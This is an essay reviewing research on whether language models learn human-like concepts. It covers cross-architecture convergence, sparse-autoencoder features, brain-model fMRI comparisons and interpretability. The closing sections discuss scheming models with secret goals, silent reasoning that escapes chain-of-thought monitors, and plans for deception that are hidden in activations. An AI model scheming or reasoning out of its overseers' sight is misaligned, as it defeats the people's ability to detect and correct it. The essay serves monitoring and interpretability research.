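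Sharing text can also make very different models behave alike. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained three types of language model on the same text: a transformer, a modern recurrent network and a third design called Mamba. After the first 80 training steps, their word probabilities always correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between different types. Across more than 1,400 versions of these and other models, three simple statistics explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities: how common a word is, how often it follows the previous few words, and how similar its meaning is to the context.

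If several types of language model predict "kite" after "fly a", they may just have learned that the words often occur together. Michaelov and colleagues studied the models' probabilities, not their activations, so their results don't rule out a shared concept of a kite. But the results do show that agreement between models with different designs is weak evidence for a shared concept when the models were trained on the same text.

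There are two replies. First, what people write about kites, for example, depends on wind, string and gravity, so a model that learns from text also learns indirectly about the world. Second, the concepts in text aren't labelled, so a model could in principle predict the same sentences using internal variables that no person would recognise. If it developed something like the human concept anyway, that would be evidence that learners with the same data tend to organise it in the same way.

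The second reply supports the convergence claim for learners with human data, but it doesn't show that a mind without that data would learn the same concept from the world. The first reply has a similar limitation, because writers have already decided what to mention and which things to group under one word.

How much a match should change our minds depends on how likely it was in either case:

new odds that a concept is natural = old odds × (chance of a match if it is natural ÷ chance of a match if it isn't)

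Suppose a language model would match people's concept 95% of the time if the concept were natural, and 90% of the time if the model had just copied it from human text. A match would then multiply the odds that the concept is natural by only 1.06. If a system that had never encountered human data would match 80% of the time for natural concepts and 20% of the time for others, a match would multiply those odds by 4. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why thousands of language models that match people could be less informative than one very different system that does.

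### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The picture models in the Platonic studies were trained without text, so their agreement with language models about broad categories can't come entirely from training on the same sentences. But photographs are also human data, since people choose the subjects and usually put them in the middle of the frame. Koepke and colleagues also tested sound and video, and again found stable agreement about broad categories but little about close neighbours. Better language models agreed slightly more with the video model and no more with the sound model, though the sound captions were very short.

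A stronger test would use recordings that people neither wrote nor selected, such as continuous data from a robot's cameras and touch sensors. Researchers could then change the robot's senses, goals and network design to see which concepts remain. The three explanations predict different results:

| Experiment | Concepts come from human text | Concepts come from similar pressures | The world favours the concepts |
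|---|---|---|---|
| No human data, but human-like senses and goals | Most matches disappear | Matches remain | Matches remain |
| No human data, and very different senses and goals | Most matches disappear | Many matches disappear | Many matches remain |

Solid objects, containers and animals would be fairer tests than kites. A robot that never encountered a kite would have no reason to represent one, just as people near the equator may have no concept of snow.

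Researchers could also train models on text in which an invented word covers an odd category, such as kites on weekdays and buckets at weekends, and compare how quickly the models learn it and an equally common ordinary category. If they learned both equally easily, human text would be enough to explain their concepts. If they needed much more text to learn the odd category, or stored it as a combination of ordinary ones, some concepts would be easier to learn regardless of who wrote the text. That could still reflect a bias in how networks learn, so researchers would need to test several very different network designs.

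None of these tests involves anticipation. To test it, researchers could take a model trained only on video and show it a clip of a child running across a field, holding a string that leads out of the frame. They could check whether the model's activations represent a kite before one comes into view, and whether they do so less when the string leads down to a dog. They could then record the brain activity of people watching the same clips, and test whether hidden objects with similar representations in the model also have similar representations in the viewers' brains. A match would be much harder to attribute to shared text, although the viewers would still know the word "kite".

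## Whether a resemblance would make models easier to interpret

Interpretability research tries to explain what a model computes in terms that people understand. For this purpose, it may not matter where a model's concept of a kite came from, because a concept learned from human text could be as easy to recognise as one that any mind would develop. Researchers mainly need to find the concept inside the model and work out what the model does with it.

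### From shared concepts to readable models

The argument that shared concepts would make models readable has five steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The model represents what it expects, or is about to write, using concepts that people have. This would follow from the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it could also follow from training on human text.
2. Current tools can find those concepts in the activations. The first step doesn't guarantee this, because a model can store a familiar concept in an unfamiliar code.
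3. People can name each concept correctly after seeing examples of what activates it.
4. The concept affects the model's output as its name suggests. Researchers have to change the activations to check this.
5. The named concepts cover enough of the model's computation that an important plan wouldn't go unnoticed.

None of these steps requires a human brain to use the concept in the same way. For example, Qwen-3 has features that become active near the end of a line of verse, and people can name and test them whether or not a poet's brain contains anything similar. A brain and a model might also share a pattern of activity that nobody can put into words, which would be little help to someone checking the model.

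Even people who use the same word may not have quite the same concept. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a study that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. The participants assumed that everyone else shared their meaning. So researchers may learn from a correct label what a feature is about without learning its exact boundaries.

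### Labels that researchers have tested

The best evidence for the third and fourth steps comes from the planning experiments. Changing Qwen-3's features for planned nouns such as "accountant" affected its choice of "an", as expected from the features' labels. Hanna and Ameisen found these features with an automatic rule, which picked out much the same ones as a manual search.

The labels also helped explain mistakes. When the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-3 failed to write "an", they had far fewer active planning features than when they succeeded. But even in successful cases, the planning features accounted for only a small part of the total influence on the next word. Hanna and Ameisen think much of the rest came from features that signal the need for an article without favouring "a" or "an".

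### Whether features recur across models

Labelling features takes a lot of work because each model has many thousands of them, and researchers usually start again for every new model. If models shared features, researchers could use one set of labels for all of them.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but use a long list of features to rebuild a layer's activations instead of predicting its update. It trained a single list for four models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. The shared list explained 80% of the variation in the models' activations on average, compared with 83% for separate lists. Features active in one model could also rebuild another model's activations, explaining about 75% of the variation.

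The training encouraged this agreement by penalising the shared list when one model's features failed to rebuild the others' activations. It did not directly reward features for having the same meaning in every model, so the transfer of labels is better evidence that the models have something in common. However, Ognev and colleagues assessed the transfer mainly on features with especially clear labels.

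*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result with a different method, which first converts each model's activations into a common format. For the same text, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 most active features, out of 32,768 possible features. The overlap was just as high for a model that wasn't used to train the feature list. In all the models, one feature responded to numbers and another to nationalities.

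Separately trained lists agree much less. Ognev and colleagues cite work in which two lists for the same model, trained on the same data from different random starting points, disagreed on most features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that a list can work well even if its features aren't reproducible. So there may be many ways to divide a model's activations into features, and the list depends partly on the tool used to make it. The model may have the concept "kite" even if only one of the lists includes it.

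Hanna and Ameisen point to some evidence that whole circuits recur across models. Claude and the much smaller Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) seem to use similar circuits to answer questions that require combining two facts. All these models learned from human text, so the similarities don't show that the structure of the world leads models to these features. They would still let researchers apply what they learn about one model to others, at least while models continue to learn from similar data.

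### Using labelled features to explain brain activity

An ordinary encoding model can show that a language model's activations predict brain activity without showing what the two have in common. Several recent studies have therefore replaced the activations with features that people can inspect.

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) uses fMRI recordings from eight people who each heard 200 sentences three times. The researchers took features from Gemma 2, added the average surprisal of each sentence, and selected the features that best predicted activity in each voxel, a small block of the brain image. An average of about 18 features per voxel predicted brain activity about as well as the model's full set of 2,304 activations.

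Many of the features made sense. Among 160 voxels that responded to abstract sentences, a feature for emotions and relationships predicted more activity in 144, and a feature for scenery predicted less in 156. The method also revealed a group of voxels that responded to sentences about people. In the five participants who clearly showed this pattern, 80% of these voxels were in an area that other studies have linked to thinking about other people's minds.

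The features formed a hierarchy from general to specific, and predictions for the brain's language areas relied disproportionately on the 128 most general ones, or 0.4% of the total. This suggests that the model and the brain share broad distinctions more than fine ones. But each voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so fMRI may average away finer distinctions the brain makes. The study also measured responses to whole sentences, so it provides little evidence about what listeners expected before each word.

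Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, compared different kinds of feature. They used fMRI recordings from eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories. GPT-4 sorted GPT-2 XL's features into categories, and two people checked a sample. At the layer with the best fit, the results were:

| Features | Correlation between predicted and real activity | Share of explained variation that only these features explain |
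|---|---|---|
| All | 0.304 | – |
| Meaning | 0.285 | 52% |
| Grammar | 0.127 | 12% |
| Linked to prediction | 0.087 | 7% |
| Particular words | 0.019 | 0% |

Features for meaning therefore did nearly as well as all the features together, but a regression on only the other features still reached 0.189. Guo and colleagues also used earlier brain research to predict which of five kinds of meaning would best match which of five brain areas. Seven of the 25 pairings were statistically significant, and six of those were among the ten they had predicted.

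Guo and colleagues based the 7% for prediction on features that tracked how uncertain the model was about the next word. If a "kite" feature became active at "fly", their method would probably class it under meaning rather than prediction. The study therefore can't show how much of the match comes from expecting particular words.

*Back to the Feature* examines timing more directly, using ECoG recordings from people listening to a story. It reports that different features predicted brain activity before and after a word began. This could mean that the brain represents an expected word differently from one it has heard. But the features that predicted activity before the word may just describe the preceding words, a problem that also affects other studies of pre-onset encoding.

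*Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features* fits one set of features to both fMRI recordings and a model's activations, then sorts them by whether they help predict the recordings, the activations or both. Features for language about the body, family and action tended to be specific to the brain, while those for colloquial expressions tended to be specific to the model. People can easily name all of these categories, so a feature can be easy to name without being shared by brains and models. Language models can also write about families, so "specific to the brain" can't mean that the model lacks the concept.

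These studies mostly use models to explain brains. There is less work in the other direction, although Xie and Alanwar cite a study in which fMRI signals improved a model's reasoning. Improving a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily make its features easier to understand.

### What the tools miss

Models divide some concepts into different units than people would look for. Qwen-3, for example, represents the rhyme "-ayed", as in "stayed" and "laid", with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. These features respond most to word fragments, often with several spellings of the same sound. People can still understand them, since linguists divide syllables in a similar way, but someone looking for a single "-ayed" feature would conclude that the model had no representation of the rhyme.

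Hanna and Ameisen wrote a rule to find these sound features. At least seven of the ten tokens that most strongly activated a feature had to start with the same vowel or end with the same consonant. The tokens also had to be short, and no more than five could be the same word. Most of the features found this way were relevant to rhyme, but the rule missed many others. An experiment that suppresses only the features found by the rule may therefore leave other rhyme features active and underestimate how much the model plans.

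In the Spanish task, a model given a description of a sea animal with eight tentacles should write "el pulpo", and the choice of "el" depends on the gender of "pulpo". The planning features that Hanna and Ameisen found responded to the target words in English, such as "octopus". English nouns have no grammatical gender, so a feature for "octopus" doesn't by itself explain the choice of "el". The feature may represent the animal in any language and get an English label because most of the training text was English. In that case, the model must add the gender somewhere else.

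Even the best lists leave part of each model unexplained. The separate lists that Ognev and colleagues trained missed about 17% of the variation in activations. The missed variation may be mostly unimportant detail, but it could also include rare features that matter a lot in a few situations. Lindsey and colleagues also found no satisfying explanation for most of the prompts they tried with circuit tracing.

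Plans may be particularly hard to capture. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders treat the concepts at each point in a text as independent of those before it. A plan to end a line with "rabbit" has to last for several words, so these tools may split it into unrelated features or miss it when it is weak.

### When a sensible label is misleading

A label usually describes what activates a feature, which may not be what the feature is for. Two of the features that Lepori and colleagues found most useful for predicting brain activity respond to the first token of a text. Someone who saw only examples might label them "start of text", which wouldn't explain why they predict brain activity. They do so because the researchers averaged each feature over the whole sentence. If a feature has a value of 12 at the first token and zero elsewhere, its average is 1.5 in a sentence of 8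 tokens and 1 in a sentence of 12, so the average indicates how many tokens the sentence has. All the sentences had the same number of words, so those with more tokens contained rarer words that Gemma 2 had split up, and the average therefore also indicated how unusual the words were.

In that case, the researchers' averaging changed the feature's role, but a model can also use one feature in several ways. Qwen-3's "accountant" features represent the word in general, so they may be active because the model has just read about an accountant or because it is planning to write the word. The label is correct in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model is planning.

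This ambiguity would matter more for a feature labelled "deception". It might be active because the model is processing a novel about a liar, because it represents a user as lying, or because it is about to produce a deceptive answer. Researchers would have to trace what the feature affects to distinguish these cases. A monitor that flagged every activation would mostly detect conversations about deception.

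Labels can also be wrong from the start. When Guo and colleagues had people check GPT-4's categories, the checkers changed 11% of its "meaning" labels. The main result held after the correction because it depended on thousands of features, and the correlation fell only from 0.285 to 0.274. Someone checking whether a model has one particular plan may depend on only a few labels, so a single mistake could change the conclusion.

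### Finding plans that a model doesn't write down

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that people can check this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warn that the method misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as developers change how they build models.

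Hanna and Ameisen are concerned about planning that never appears in a model's chain of thought. Researchers have induced models to scheme, meaning to work towards secret goals, and caught them by reading their chains of thought. A model that could plan entirely within its activations might scheme undetected. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in Qwen-3, but its planning improved with size, and they recommend monitoring it as models grow.

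Newer models can do more without writing anything down. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

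One of AISI's tests used maths problems that models had to solve without written working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Previously tested models could only solve problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. The result shows how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, though solving a maths problem this way is not scheming.

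This ability seems to depend partly on how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Perplexity is another way to express average surprisal:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal in bits)

Lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI found that some changes to a model's design improve silent reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write in their chains of thought. The company expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, although it calls its measures imperfect.

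If people can learn less from what models write, they will have more reason to examine models' activations. Those activations would be easier to interpret if models shared people's concepts, because a plan involving "monitor" and "avoid" is easier to recognise than one involving concepts people don't have. But a model with the same concepts as people could still have different goals, and could plan to deceive them even if it represented honesty exactly as they do.

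Finding a planned word is also much easier than finding a hidden goal. Hanna and Ameisen knew which word they were looking for and could trace the model's computation backwards from it. A hidden goal might affect many decisions without producing any single word that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing backwards from a more general action, such as refusing a request or making a suggestion, but researchers would first have to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to that action.

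The plans in these experiments also reached no further than the next word or the end of the next line. A model working on a long task may write thousands of words and use other programs. It could keep a goal in its activations, work it out again at each step, or leave itself hints in its notes. Methods that find "rabbit" at a line break might detect only a goal kept in the activations.

We also may not be able to infer from one task whether a model plans on another. Qwen-3 uses different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and Hanna and Ameisen think models acquire planning piecemeal, starting with the common tasks that most improve their predictions. Tools for checking large models are also scarce, and few researchers outside the companies that build models have traced circuits in models with more than 8 billion parameters.

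A missed feature matters more when researchers are trying to remove a plan than when they are trying to detect one. Suppose a plan uses three features, and a search has a 60% chance of finding each one independently. The search would find at least one of them 94% of the time, which might be enough to raise suspicion if the label was informative. It would find all three only 22% of the time, so an attempt to remove the plan would usually leave part of it behind. A real plan may involve features that the same search tends to miss, which would lower the chance of finding even one.
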